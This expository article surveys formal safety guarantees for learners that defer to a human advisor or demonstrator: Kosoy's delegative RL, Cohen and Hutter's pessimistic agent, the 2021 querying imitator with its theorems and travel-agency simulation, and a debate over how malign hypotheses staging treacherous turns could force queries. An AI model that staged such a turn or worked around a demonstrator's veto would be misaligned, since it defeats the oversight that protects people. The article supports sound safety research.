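The main theorem bounds the learner's regret, which is how much less reward it expects than the best possible policy would earn, on a scale from 0 to 1. A reward n steps ahead counts for γⁿ of its value, so the learner effectively plans over about 1/(1 − γ) steps. For γ close enough to 1, and whichever of the N hypotheses is true, the regret is less than

C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1) · (1 − γ)]^(1/4),

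where A is the number of actions, t measures how costly a non-fatal mistake can be, and C is a constant. If the planning horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret falls by a factor of 10, and the number of delegations grows by about the same factor. Delegations therefore become a much smaller share of all steps.

Finite-time guarantees are rare when mistakes can be fatal, but this one requires finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer must choose the planning horizon in advance. The bound also weakens severely as N grows. With a million hypotheses and C equal to 1, it is vacuous until the horizon exceeds 10^37 steps. The theorem does not cover the universal prior, which has infinitely many hypotheses.

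The assumption about the advisor is also demanding, since people sometimes make fatal mistakes. The check considers only whether the advisor might take an action, not how rarely. If the advisor takes a fatal action once in a billion times, the true hypothesis gives that action a positive probability and so no longer triggers a delegation. A malign hypothesis could then recommend the action, and the learner might take it at the first opportunity.

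Kosoy considered several weaker assumptions. An earlier version of the theory allowed the advisor a small chance of entering a trap, as long as that chance shrank quickly enough as the planning horizon grew, but it also required the advisor's most likely action to be the best one. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017) calls this requirement a rather strong assumption and replaces it with sanity. Kosoy has also suggested judging safety by the advisor's beliefs instead of by the true environment. The learner would then be only as safe as those beliefs are accurate, although the advisor would still consider it the best possible learner to build.

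The 2019 announcement *New paper*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Kosoy was a research associate, describes a variant in which the learner can prevent catastrophes that the advisor could not prevent alone. It also reports that, under certain assumptions, nobody, including the advisor, can corrupt the learner's rewards or the advice it receives. MIRI acknowledges that all these models still make many unrealistic simplifications.

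### Acting on the worst plausible case

Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) removed the restriction to finitely many hypotheses. Its agent also earns rewards and can hand decisions to a mentor, which is a person or policy known to be safe. The agent considers an infinite list of world-models, which are hypotheses about how observations and rewards depend on everything that has happened so far.

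At each step, the agent shortlists its most probable world-models, adding them in order of posterior weight until they hold more than a fraction β of the total. It scores each policy by the lowest expected reward that any model on the shortlist predicts for it, and prefers the policy with the highest score. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posterior and calculates how well the mentor would do. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case score by more than a random margin, the mentor acts. The mentor also acts if every policy has a worst-case score of zero.

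The safety theorem concerns any event E that has not yet happened, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. Over the agent's whole lifetime, the probability that it causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the prior weight of the true world-model and c is a positive constant that depends on E. Nobody has to describe E to the agent or even be able to recognise it when it happens. A program does need to be able to detect E within the computing limits that the agent's world-models obey.

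The proof uses a second world-model that is identical to the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The constant c is the ratio of its prior weight to that of the true model. Until E happens, both models predict the same data, so the ratio stays the same. A constant ratio usually protects malign hypotheses, but here it helps keep the second model on the shortlist. As long as that model is on the shortlist, any action that would cause E has a worst-case score of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers. The second model could leave the shortlist only if the true model's weight fell very low, and the probability that this weight ever falls to 1/k of its prior value is at most 1/k.

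The required pessimism can be extreme. Suppose the true model takes 1,000 bits to describe and the warning takes another 20. To keep the probability of causing E below 1%, the shortlist can omit only about 2^(−1027) of the total weight. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone for an initial period, after which the true model would have a much larger weight. If that weight reached 1/100, the shortlist could omit about one part in ten billion. But watching the mentor doesn't reduce the weight of malign models that predict everything correctly during that period. If they have a billion times the weight of the true model, the shortlist can omit only about one part in 10^17.

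An agent that avoids unprecedented events does not necessarily behave like its mentor. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns a reward of 1 while tails earns 1/2. The agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is. An observer who tests whether the choices are fair will eventually become 99% certain that they are not, which would have been unlikely if the mentor had made every choice. The safety theorem doesn't exclude this outcome, because the agent can supply most of the evidence before the mentor makes the choice that brings the observer to 99% certainty.

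### Errors in finite time

Kosoy's learner acts alone only when its plausible hypotheses agree that the advisor might take the action, and the pessimistic agent does so only when every model on its shortlist predicts some reward. In both designs, a true or suitably cautious hypothesis with a small share of the weight can block an action that all the others favour.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero, if the true rewards never drop below some positive minimum. Neither result sets a time limit, so the agent could perform worse than its mentor, or keep asking for help, for any finite length of time. Cohen and Hutter wish they had finite bounds, but explain that traps make regret bounds impossible in fully general environments. Kosoy bounds both regret and delegations in finite time,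 but only for a finite list of hypotheses and an advisor who never makes a fatal mistake. If the person being copied causes an event rarely instead of never, a learner has to compare probabilities. The 2021 design described in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* does this, and asks for help when plausible models disagree about the probabilities.

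## 2021: An imitation learner that asks when its best hypotheses disagree

In February 2021, Michael Cohen announced this imitation learner in the post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* and argued that its design limits how much a mesa-optimizer could accomplish. Cohen and colleagues describe the error bounds in the underlying paper as the first finite ones for an agent acting in a fully general environment. The bounds are extremely loose. In the paper's simulation, the learner asks for help about 490 times, while the theorems' upper bound is more than 10^19 requests.

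### Imitation without restarts

An imitator's small errors can build up even when the environment restarts after each episode. Suppose a simple imitator errs with probability ε per action in the situations the demonstrator would meet. Its mistakes lead it into other situations, where it may err more often, so the bound on its errors over an episode of T steps grows to T²ε. With a thousand steps and an error rate of one in a million, the bound is already one error per episode.

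Some tasks can't be restarted. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sales representative who emails clients. Nobody can reset a client relationship after a bad message, and no simulation would cover everything real clients need.

The imitator therefore has no separate training phase. At each step, either the imitator or the demonstrator picks an action, and the environment responds with an observation. The environment and the demonstrator may both behave randomly, and their behaviour may depend on the entire history. Because the imitator doesn't plan, it only has to predict the demonstrator, not the environment. Each of its hypotheses gives a probability for the demonstrator's next action after any history. If the imitator relied on a malign hypothesis, it would take the action that the hypothesis falsely predicted.

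### The rule for acting and asking

At each step the imitator does the following.

1. It computes the posterior weight of every hypothesis from the demonstrator's past actions alone. The imitator's own actions don't affect the weights, so it cannot mistake its own habits for evidence about the demonstrator.
2. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight, w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ and so on, and forms the top set. The nth hypothesis belongs to the top set if wₙ ≥ α(w₁ + … + wₙ), where α is a threshold that the designer chooses.
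3. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives to that action.
4. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability it makes a query, and the demonstrator chooses the action.

If four hypotheses have weights of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and α is 0.05, the top set contains the first three. The fourth is excluded because its 2% of the total is less than α. The top set never has more than 1/α members, because the nth-largest weight is at most 1/n of the sum of the first n. Any hypothesis whose posterior weight exceeds α is always in the top set.

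The pessimistic agent of 2020 used the worst case among its leading hypotheses to estimate expected rewards. Cohen and colleagues apply the same idea to the probabilities of actions, so any hypothesis in the top set can veto an action by giving it a low probability. For example, an imitator might be driving a car when a malign hypothesis attempts its treacherous turn. The human driver would almost certainly brake, the malign hypothesis predicts a swerve, and α is one in a million.

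| | Posterior weight | Brake | Swerve | Ask the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True hypothesis | 0.1% | 1 − 10^(−9) | 10^(−9) | – |
| Malign hypothesis | 99.9% | 0 | 1 | – |
| Bayesian mixture | – | 0.001 | 0.999 | – |
| Imitator | – | 0 | 10^(−9) | 1 − 10^(−9) |

A predictor that acted on the mixture would swerve, but the imitator asks the human, who brakes. The malign hypothesis gave braking a probability of zero, so it loses all its weight. Its 999-to-1 advantage makes no difference as long as the true hypothesis is in the top set. As Cohen pointed out in the comments beneath *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, stopping a single malign hypothesis with n times the weight of the truth takes one query rather than n. But if α were 1%, the true hypothesis would have too little weight to be in the top set, and the imitator would certainly swerve.

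Malign hypotheses can also use a veto to make the imitator ask, which gives them a small amount of influence. Suppose the demonstrator turns the car left or right with equal probability, and a malign hypothesis that prefers right predicts "right" with certainty. The minimum probabilities across the hypotheses are then 0 for left and 1/2 for right, so the imitator turns right by itself half the time and asks the other half. The demonstrator answers "right" to half of those queries, so the car turns right with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2. But a single answer of "left" eliminates the malign hypothesis.

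In general, while the true hypothesis is in the top set, the probability that the imitator takes a given action without asking is at most the probability that the demonstrator would take it. Queries add at most θ, the query probability, times the demonstrator's probability. The action's total probability is therefore at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's. The car example reaches this limit, since θ is 1/2 and the probability rises by a factor of 1.5.

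### Five theorems

Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis, A the number of possible actions, and

S = A · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12).

In the paper's own numbering, the results are these.

1. The expected sum of θ³ over the imitator's entire future is at most S.
2. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true hypothesis stays in the top set forever.
3. Let d be the difference between the demonstrator's probability for an action and the probability that the imitator takes it without asking, added up over all actions. If the true hypothesis stays in the top set, the expected sum of d³ over all steps is at most S/(1 − α/w).
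4. If the true hypothesis stays in the top set, the KL divergence between what happens in the first t steps under the imitator and what would happen under the demonstrator is at most (St²)^(1/3)/(1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w).
5. Take any event in the first t steps, and let p be its probability if the demonstrator makes every choice. Let q be the probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true hypothesis stays in the top set. Then q ≤ t²S/(27·W(z)³), where z = (t²S/(27p))^(1/3) and W is the Lambert function, defined by W(z)·e^(W(z)) = z.

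Together, the first three results show that the imitator becomes accurate while its queries become rarer, with a known probability of failure. All three are needed because an imitator could copy the demonstrator perfectly by asking at every step, or satisfy any limit on queries by never asking.

Theorem 1 allows infinitely many queries. For example, if θ were 1/√t at step t, the sum of its cubes would be about 2.6, but the imitator would make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and would never stop querying. The theorem does imply that the expected number of queries in t steps is at most (St²)^(1/3), which grows more slowly than t.

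Theorem 4 uses the direction of KL divergence that penalises the imitator for causing events that the demonstrator would not. While the true hypothesis is in the top set, the imitator cannot do anything that the demonstrator would never do, though the demonstrator might do some things that the imitator never does. The bound on the total divergence grows with t^(2/3), so the divergence per step shrinks to zero, but Cohen acknowledged in the comments that no amount of data would bring the bound on the total close to zero.

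Theorem 5 is the safety result. The complete probability of a bad event under the imitator is at most q plus the α/w from Theorem 2. An equivalent form is easier to read:

p ≥ q · exp(−(t²S/q)^(1/3)).

An event with substantial probability under the imitator must therefore have at least some minimum probability under the demonstrator. As with the pessimistic agent, nobody has to describe the event in advance. But q falls very slowly as p falls. When p is already tiny, replacing it with its tenth power, for instance going from 10^(−100) to 10^(−1000), makes the guaranteed value of q only about a thousand times smaller.

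### How the proof works

Most of the work goes into proving a sixth theorem, that when a predictor only watches a sequence, the lowest predictions from the top set converge to the true probabilities. The expected squared difference between the true probability and the lowest one, summed over all steps and all possible next items, is at most α^(−3)(24/w + 12).

The proof starts with a mixture of the n leading hypotheses for some fixed n. These hypotheses change as data arrive, so this is not an ordinary Bayesian mixture, and the combined predictions can fail to add up to 1. But the total weighted probability that the n leading hypotheses give to the data is always at least w times the true probability and at most the total for the full mixture. Cohen and colleagues use these two limits to show that the expected inconsistency over all time is at most 1/w. They conclude that the total squared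 error of the n-hypothesis mixture is at most 6/w + 3.

The next step uses the bounds on mixtures to bound the errors of single hypotheses. The mixture of the best five hypotheses differs from the mixture of the best four only in including the fifth. If both mixtures are close to the truth, the fifth hypothesis must be close as well, unless its share of the weight is too small to affect the mixture much. Each member of the top set has a share of at least α, so its squared error can exceed those of the mixtures by a factor of at most about 1/α². The set can have as many as 1/α members, so summing their errors contributes another factor of 1/α, which gives the α^(−3) in the theorem.

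Unlike this predictor, the imitator sees what the demonstrator would do only when it asks, so disagreement among the leading hypotheses produces evidence against the wrong ones only with probability θ. The squared disagreement, θ², is therefore multiplied by another θ, and Theorem 1 bounds a sum of cubes.

Theorem 2 has a much shorter proof. Like the pessimistic agent's guarantee, it relies on the fact that the true hypothesis's weight is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior value. This holds because the expected value of the weight's reciprocal never increases, whatever the other hypotheses predict.

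The proof of Theorem 5 multiplies the factors of 1 + θ over all steps. For example, ten steps with a query probability of 10% would allow an event's probability to grow by a factor of at most 2.6. But Theorem 1 limits queries only on average, and a rare event might occur mainly in unusual histories where the imitator asks far more often. If the event has probability q, the sum of θ³ in those histories could average as much as S/q, which is why the bound improves so slowly for rarer events.

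### A simulated travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a simulation of an expensive travel agency with three fussy clients. When a client wants a restaurant, the demonstrator answers yes or no to four questions: whether it should have many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties, and a look that suits Instagram. For each client and each question, the demonstrator says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. There are 12 such probabilities, so the imitator has 3^12 = 531,441 hypotheses. A client quits if the recommendations become more than 100 times as likely under another set of probabilities as under the correct one.

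The hypotheses all have the same prior weight, so w is 1/531,441. The posterior at step 1,000 of one run confirms the equal weighting. By then the demonstrator had answered 44 requests from the second client and recommended a Michelin star every time. The posterior weight for a star probability of 1/3 was 2^(−69.7) times the weight for a probability of 1. This ratio is (1/3)^44, which the 44 recommendations would produce on their own if the prior weights were equal.

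The same run shows how cautious the rule is. The second client's true probabilities are 2/3 for vegetarian options, 1 for a star, 1/3 for local specialties and 1 for Instagram. At step 1,000 the true values for this client have more than 99.999% of the posterior weight. But α is 10^(−14), so many hypotheses with one or two wrong values are still in the top set. Working through the top set gives these probabilities for the imitator's response to a request:

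| Recommendation (always starred and photogenic) | Demonstrator | Imitator without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian options, local specialties | 6/27 | 2/27 |
| Vegetarian options, no local specialties | 12/27 | 3/27 |
| No vegetarian options, local specialties | 3/27 | 2/27 |
| No vegetarian options, no local specialties | 6/27 | 3/27 |
| Ask the demonstrator | – | 17/27 |

The imitator still asks 63% of the time, although an ordinary Bayesian mixture would by then predict this client's recommendations almost perfectly.

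It becomes independent soon afterwards. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it made an average of 486.75 ± 52.63 queries per run, or about 1.5% of all steps. This percentage makes it look a little more independent than it is, because on most steps no client makes a request and every hypothesis agrees that the right action is to do nothing. Queries come to roughly 4% of client requests.

No client quit in any of the 20 runs. This is limited evidence of safety, because even if each run had a 14% chance of losing a client, all 20 would be clean about 5% of the time. The simulation also contains no malign hypotheses. Every hypothesis is a fixed list of 12 probabilities, so none can behave well for a while and then change. The simulation shows that the imitator can learn efficiently when the competing hypotheses are ordinary, but it does not test the veto against a treacherous turn.

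### What the theorems guarantee for the travel agency

With 17 possible actions (16 recommendations and doing nothing), S is about 2.2 × 10^50. The table compares the theorems' bounds for this example with the actual result, or with a limit that holds for any imitator using this rule.

| Quantity over 32,768 steps | Bound from the theorems | Actual value or obvious limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the truth ever leaves the top set | 5.3 × 10^(−9) | – |
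| Sum of θ³ | 2.2 × 10^50 | At most 32,768 |
| Expected number of queries | 6.2 × 10^19 | About 487 |
| KL divergence from the demonstrator | 6.2 × 10^19 | At most 22,713 |

Only the first bound is informative. Theorem 1 allows an imitator to ask at every step for more than 10^50 steps. A computer that had taken one step every nanosecond since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10^26 steps.

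Theorem 5 gives a value of q below 1 only if p is less than exp(−6.2 × 10^19). Even the least likely sequence of requests and recommendations from the simulated demonstrator has a probability above exp(−300,000), so the theorem provides no information about any event that the demonstrator might cause, such as a client quitting through an unlucky run of recommendations.

The guarantee is strong, however, for events that the demonstrator would never cause. The demonstrator always recommends a starred restaurant to the second client. While the true hypothesis is in the top set, the lowest probability for an unstarred restaurant is zero, so the imitator cannot recommend one. By Theorem 2, the chance that it ever recommends one is at most 5.3 × 10^(−9). This argument needs only the veto and the short proof about posterior weights, and it does not depend on S. The same argument covers a treacherous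 turn to an action that the demonstrator would never take.

### Why the bounds are so much larger than the behaviour

A rough calculation accounts for the observed number of queries. To leave the top set, a wrong hypothesis must fall to about 10^(−14) of the total weight, which takes 46.5 bits of evidence. If a client's true probability for some feature is 1/3, each answer from the demonstrator gives an average of 1/3 bit of evidence against the alternative of 2/3. The imitator therefore needs about 140 answers per client, or 420 for all three. The observed average is somewhat higher, partly because a client's slowest feature determines when the queries stop.

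On this account, the number of queries grows with the logarithm of 1/α. Reducing α from 10^(−14) to 10^(−28) would roughly double the queries in the simulation but multiply the bound in Theorem 1 by 10^42.

The difference arises partly because the proof allows for 1/α hypotheses in the top set, here 10^14, though only 531,441 exist. Using the true number would reduce S to about 10^42, which is still too large to be useful. The proof also assumes that every member of the top set has the smallest share permitted, so a member's large errors barely affect the mixture. In the simulation, hypotheses that are nearly or exactly right soon hold most of the weight.

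The factor of 1/w instead comes from the possibility that data eliminate wrong hypotheses one at a time, as in Poland and Hutter's example of rivals that each switch at a different step. In the travel agency, a single answer tests all the hypotheses about that client at once. The classical bound for the full mixture, ln(1/w), is only 13.2 here.

If a theorem covers every class of hypotheses, its bound must depend to some extent on 1/w, because malign hypotheses that start predicting wrongly at different steps could each force a query. The main dispute about the paper became whether this would make the number of queries unworkable. A class of 531,441 deterministic hypotheses could force at most 531,440 such queries, one for each wrong hypothesis, so a bound of 10^19 is far above even the worst case.

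Theorem 5 has another weakness that better limits on queries would not fix. Its factor of 1 + θ equals 2 when the imitator is certain to ask, even though the demonstrator then makes the choice and the event's probability doesn't change. If the query probabilities in a run add up to 487, the product of these factors is at least 2^487, or more than 10^146. A useful version would have to account for how little harm the imitator can do while it asks about nearly everything.

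In the comments, Paul Christiano asked whether the chance of a catastrophe could be kept within 1 + ε times the demonstrator's own chance, for some small ε. Cohen believed that this approach could achieve that but had not proved it. He was 75% confident that the weakness lay in the proof technique rather than the algorithm, but in the paper he and his colleagues write that they do not know whether the cubic dependence on α can be improved.

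### What the theorems assume

The set of hypotheses can be infinite, as long as its members can be listed one by one and each has a positive prior weight. The set of all computer programs meets this condition. Cohen and colleagues suggest using only programs that run in linear time, with a simplicity prior. This restriction makes the imitator computable, but still far too slow to use. Researchers disagree about whether the results apply to neural networks, which do not keep a weighted list of hypotheses.

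The designer also has to set α below w, the prior weight of the true hypothesis, preferably by a few orders of magnitude. That requires an estimate of w, and Cohen and colleagues say they can offer no general guidance on how to get one. If α is too high, the true hypothesis may never be in the top set. Lowering α raises the bound in Theorem 1, which grows as 1/w⁴ when α is a fixed fraction of w. If w is 2^(−1000) and α is a thousand times smaller, the bound is about 2^4035 times the number of actions.

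The paper again suggests letting the demonstrator act alone for an initial period. If half the weight belongs to hypotheses that confidently predict the wrong action, one answer from the demonstrator roughly doubles the weight of the truth, and 1,000 such answers could make up for 1,000 bits. This still does not help against malign hypotheses that predict the whole period correctly. The initial period also isn't enough by itself to make the bounds useful, because even if the truth had half the weight and α were 1/1000, S would be about 10^12 for the travel agency's 17 actions.

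Theorems 4 and 5 also require fairness, which means that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose the earlier actions. A client who stops trusting recommendations after learning that a machine wrote them would violate this condition, as would a demonstrator who grows careless after too many queries. Vanessa Kosoy noted in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that a person taking an action and an AI taking it are physically different events, and that an attacker might exploit the difference. Christiano raised the related concern that waiting for a person may not always be safe, especially if many systems stop to ask at once. In the formal setting, the demonstrator always answers within the same step.

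The guarantees all compare the imitator with the demonstrator, so they imply good conduct only if the demonstrator behaves well. They also do not promise better results than the demonstrator would get. Cohen and Hutter had hoped that their pessimistic agent would significantly outperform some mentors, though they argued for this only informally. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues later proposed using such an imitator to constrain a reward-seeking agent in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025).

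All five theorems also assume realizability. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that without this assumption the imitator would still avoid bad events if the closest available hypothesis gave them a low probability, but they leave the proof to others. Realizability is often difficult to satisfy because a learner that models the whole world must also model itself. The imitator avoids this difficulty because it only has to be larger than the demonstrator it is modelling.

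In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) try to do without the prior. They object that Bayesian designs need a prior that contains the truth, or something close to it, and a posterior that can be computed. They instead assume that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, and their learner asks for help when the current situation is unfamiliar. As the number of steps grows, the learner's total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero.

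This result requires the learner to know a sufficiently simple class of policies that includes the mentor's. For example, the class can have a finite Littlestone dimension, which measures how many mistakes an adversary can force on a learner that knows the class. The set of all linear-time programs has an infinite Littlestone dimension, because it contains a program for every pattern of answers to any finite list of distinct questions, so an adversary can force any number of mistakes. Plaut and colleagues prove that without some such restriction, any learner whose query rate falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The 2021 theorems are consistent with this, since their bounds become arbitrarily weak as the prior weight of the true hypothesis shrinks. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends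 the similarity approach to agents that also pursue rewards in environments with infinitely many states and no resets.

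## 2021: How many questions the learner must ask if malign hypotheses outweigh the true one

With the imitator's veto, each attempted treacherous turn becomes a question for the demonstrator. In the comments beneath *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Paul Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy and Michael Cohen debated how many such questions there could be. They agreed on most of the mathematics but disagreed about the malign-to-true ratio, which is the total weight of all malign hypotheses divided by the weight of the true one. Cohen's best guess was that the ratio is below 1, while Christiano thought it might well exceed 2^100.

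### A case that forces about 1/w questions

Christiano described N equally weighted hypotheses about a person who behaves deterministically. One is true, with prior weight w = 1/N. The learner faces N decisions, any of which could be catastrophic. On one decision, every wrong hypothesis supports the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a different wrong hypothesis counts against the correct action and all the rest support it.

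On every decision, then, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others. The majority is right every time but one, and the learner can't tell which time that is, so it has to keep asking. Cohen replied that the decisions aren't perfectly symmetrical, because the answers eliminate wrong hypotheses, but accepted the conclusion. If the dangerous decision is equally likely to come at any point, the learner asks about N/2 questions on average, because the answer on that decision eliminates all the remaining wrong hypotheses.

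This class is very easy to learn by the usual standard, because a learner that always followed the majority would know the truth after one mistake. But that mistake would be the catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues avoid this difficulty in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* by assuming similarity between situations, and their bound on queries doesn't involve the prior weight of the truth. But Christiano's N decisions need not resemble one another, so this assumption would not reduce the number of questions there.

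Christiano guessed that the true hypothesis about a real person has a prior weight w below 2^(−10^14), which makes asking 1/w questions infeasible. Cohen answered that a real learner would start in a very different situation from Christiano's case. If its first observation were a whole paragraph of text, at least half of the hypotheses with more weight than the truth would have predicted it wrongly. As long as each observation keeps eliminating a large share of the wrong hypotheses, the evidence required grows only with log(1/w). For Christiano's figure, that is still 10^14 bits, or 12.5 terabytes, that the mixture could not have predicted, although much of it could come from existing records.

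If this first phase ever ends, the remaining wrong hypotheses can all predict correctly but err on purpose, each at its own step. Cohen expected the true hypothesis's weight by then to be roughly the weight of the correct model divided by the weight of the treacherous ones, which is far larger than 2^(−10^14). Christiano found this plausible but pointed out that the theorem doesn't use it, and that a safety argument that relies on it should prove it. Cohen agreed, but worried that a formal version might only restate the claim in symbols as "Assumption 2".

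### Kosoy's voting rule

Kosoy then sketched an algorithm that relies on the ratio. It assumes two possible actions, 0 and 1, and deterministic hypotheses. The designer knows a lower limit δ on the prior weight of the true hypothesis and an upper limit ε on the total prior weight of the malign ones. The learner first discards every hypothesis with a prior weight below δ. It then adds up the prior weights of the remaining hypotheses that predict 0 and, separately, of those that predict 1.

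- If one side outweighs the other by more than ε, the learner takes the heavier side's action.
- If all the survivors agree, it takes the action they agree on.
- Otherwise it asks the person, and eliminates every hypothesis that predicted the wrong answer.

Cohen explained why the first rule is safe. Malign hypotheses have a total weight of at most ε, so a side that leads by more than ε would still lead without them. The learner therefore does what it would have done with no malign hypotheses in its prior.

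To count the questions, let M be the total prior weight of the survivors. The learner asks only when the two sides differ by at most ε, so the heavier side weighs at most (M + ε)/2. The answer eliminates one side or the other, which at least halves the amount by which M exceeds ε. M is at most 1 to begin with, so after log₂(1/ε) questions it is at most 2ε. Each survivor weighs at least δ, so no more than 2ε/δ of them are left, and every later question eliminates at least one. The total is therefore at most

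log₂(1/ε) + 2ε/δ,

or, as Kosoy writes it without the constants, O(log(1/ε) + ε/δ). Once M is below ε, neither side can lead by enough to win the vote, and the learner acts only on unanimous advice.

The following table uses a true hypothesis of 1,000 bits, with a prior weight of 2^(−1000).

| Malign-to-true ratio | Questions until M is at most 2ε | Further questions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
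| 10,000 | 987 | 20,000 |
| 2^100 | 900 | 2.5 × 10^30 |

With a ratio of 10,000, someone who answered one question a minute would finish in about 350 hours. A ratio of 2^100 puts the true hypothesis at a disadvantage of 100 bits, a tenth of its own length. Finishing would then take up to 80 trillion years, even at a billion answers a second. In Christiano's case the ratio is N − 1, so Kosoy's rule does no better there than asking every time. The rule's advantage is that a tiny w no longer matters much if the malign hypotheses have tiny weights too.

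Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions for Bayesian predictors and deterministic people. If the person acts partly at random, a malign hypothesis can shift the probabilities slightly instead of making an outright error, and Christiano expected the bound to grow with the square of the ratio. For a ratio of 10,000, the bound would then be something like 100 million questions. Cohen was less sure that the result would carry over so easily, because probabilities that shrink to zero can still add up to infinity.

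The bound depends on the number of hypotheses as well as their weight, so a single malign hypothesis adds only one question, however heavy it is. Christiano argued, however, that if one malign program is 100 bits shorter than the true one, there must be around 2^100 malign programs no longer than the true one, because anyone could pad the short program with extra bits. Those 100 bits are enough to make each copy err at a different step. If the padding did nothing, the copies would all err at the same step, and one answer would eliminate them all.

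Kosoy acknowledged weaknesses in the assumptions. One assumption is that a predictor without malign hypotheses is safe. Kosoy had earlier called a similar assumption "cheating", because a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a harmless hypothesis. For example, one careful driver might pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, but a car that follows first one and then the other could hit it. Kosoy suggested assuming instead that any dangerous strategy takes many bits to describe, even given a description of the demonstrator. The rule also covers only attacks through the learner's predictions. A malign hypothesis might instead exploit the physical side effects of running its program. The best defence Kosoy knew against this was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it.

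Christiano also raised a problem with the amount of computation required. An efficient learner would probably run only one hypothesis most of the time, but Kosoy's rule has to run every surviving hypothesis to count the votes. In the worst case, this multiplies the computation for each prediction by the same ratio that determines the number of questions.

### Whether the truth is simpler than a program that contains it

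Christiano thought it quite possible that the intended model would have a disadvantage of 100 bits. If models are a trillion bits long, it would be surprising for the shortest intended model and the shortest treacherous one to have lengths within 0.0000001% of each other. Even that small a difference is 1,000 bits, which could require an absurd number of questions. He allowed an exception for a model that cleanly separates its skills from its values, because its honest and treacherous versions could share nearly everything.

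Cohen's best guess was that the treacherous model is longer than the true one, because the part of it that computes the truth is itself a model and should be simpler than the whole.

Christiano answered that a part can be more complex than the program that contains it. Suppose the true hypothesis is a simulation of a particular person. A short program could run some process X, treat the output of X as a second program, and run that. If the second program is the simulation, it is a subroutine of the short program but could be much longer when written out in full. People are compressible, so Christiano expected the simplest model of a person to have this form even without treachery.

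Cohen's argument could still hold if the honest model can use whatever reasoning the treacherous agent used to compress the person. Christiano considered this the central issue. If the honest model can always do this, the simplest model is honest and the veto is unnecessary. Cohen accepted that implication and called it "my mainline opinion", with the imitator as protection in case it was wrong. Cohen then guessed that the difference in length is normally distributed noise. If the noise were centred on zero with a standard deviation of 100 bits, the chance of a disadvantage of at least 100 bits would be about 16%.

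Cohen also asked whether Christiano's reasoning implied an endless regress. If some treacherous model μ₁ tends to beat the true model μ₀, then on data that μ₁ generates, another treacherous model μ₂ should beat μ₁, and so on. Christiano saw no reason for a second step. He argued that the first treacherous model wins because it replaces a bad simplicity prior with a better one and finds the truth faster, and that this improvement is available only once.

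Kosoy also argued against worrying about a high ratio. If our laws of physics were much easier to describe as part of a malign simulation, we would almost certainly be living in one. The simulation would probably end after the attack, so we would have bigger problems than AI risk. Christiano replied that the simplest algorithm that predicts well on a given computer will probably reason about which parts of reality are important, but that this is no evidence that reality itself works that way. Kosoy later withdrew the argument, conceding that a malign hypothesis can explain very well why an AI is at a point suitable for an attack, and that this greatly shortens the hypothesis's bridge rules, which specify where the data come from. Cohen and Hutter still make a similar argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, writing that if the agents' hypothesis were the simpler one,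 we should believe that something like a demon has been feeding us our own observations.

### Cohen's estimates in bits

In the comments on *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, Cohen tried to quantify the dispute by comparing the agents' hypothesis with a program that picks out important data streams directly, which would count on the side of the truth. Each range is Cohen's 50% interval for what the estimate would become after an hour of thought.

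| What has to be specified | Estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not started before they can control it | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control it | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to reproduce important data streams | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to make a treacherous turn | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total with agents | 96 | |
| Direct program | 30 | 18–100 |

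Both hypotheses then need the same number of bits to pick out one particular camera from all the important data streams. By Cohen's estimates, the agents need 66 more bits in total than the direct program, which gives them less than 10^-19 of its weight. The ranges also allow the opposite result, since the low ends for the agents add up to only 47 bits and the direct program might take 100.

Christiano thought the agents were being compared with the wrong competitor. If a short program can search many universes for important decisions, another short program can search them for signals that agents built to be found, and the signals should be easier to describe. The search for signals would replace the first three rows of the table with something that takes far fewer bits. Cohen agreed that it would save bits, but guessed that the two searches were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. The program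 that looks for signals also needs rules for combining several of them and for reading them as bits. Cohen lowered the third estimate from 40 bits to 25, which still left the agents 51 bits behind.

The fourth and fifth rows together imply that about one civilisation in a million would attempt the plan. Christiano found that surprisingly low, though not indefensible. Cohen justified the fifth row by arguing that most agents who reproduce the right data would do so to survive, because they would believe that their simulation ends if they output a wrong bit.

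Christiano still considered the comparison "a blow-out" in the agents' favour. Neither of them could measure any row of the table. On Cohen's figures, Kosoy's learner would ask hardly any questions after the logarithmic phase.

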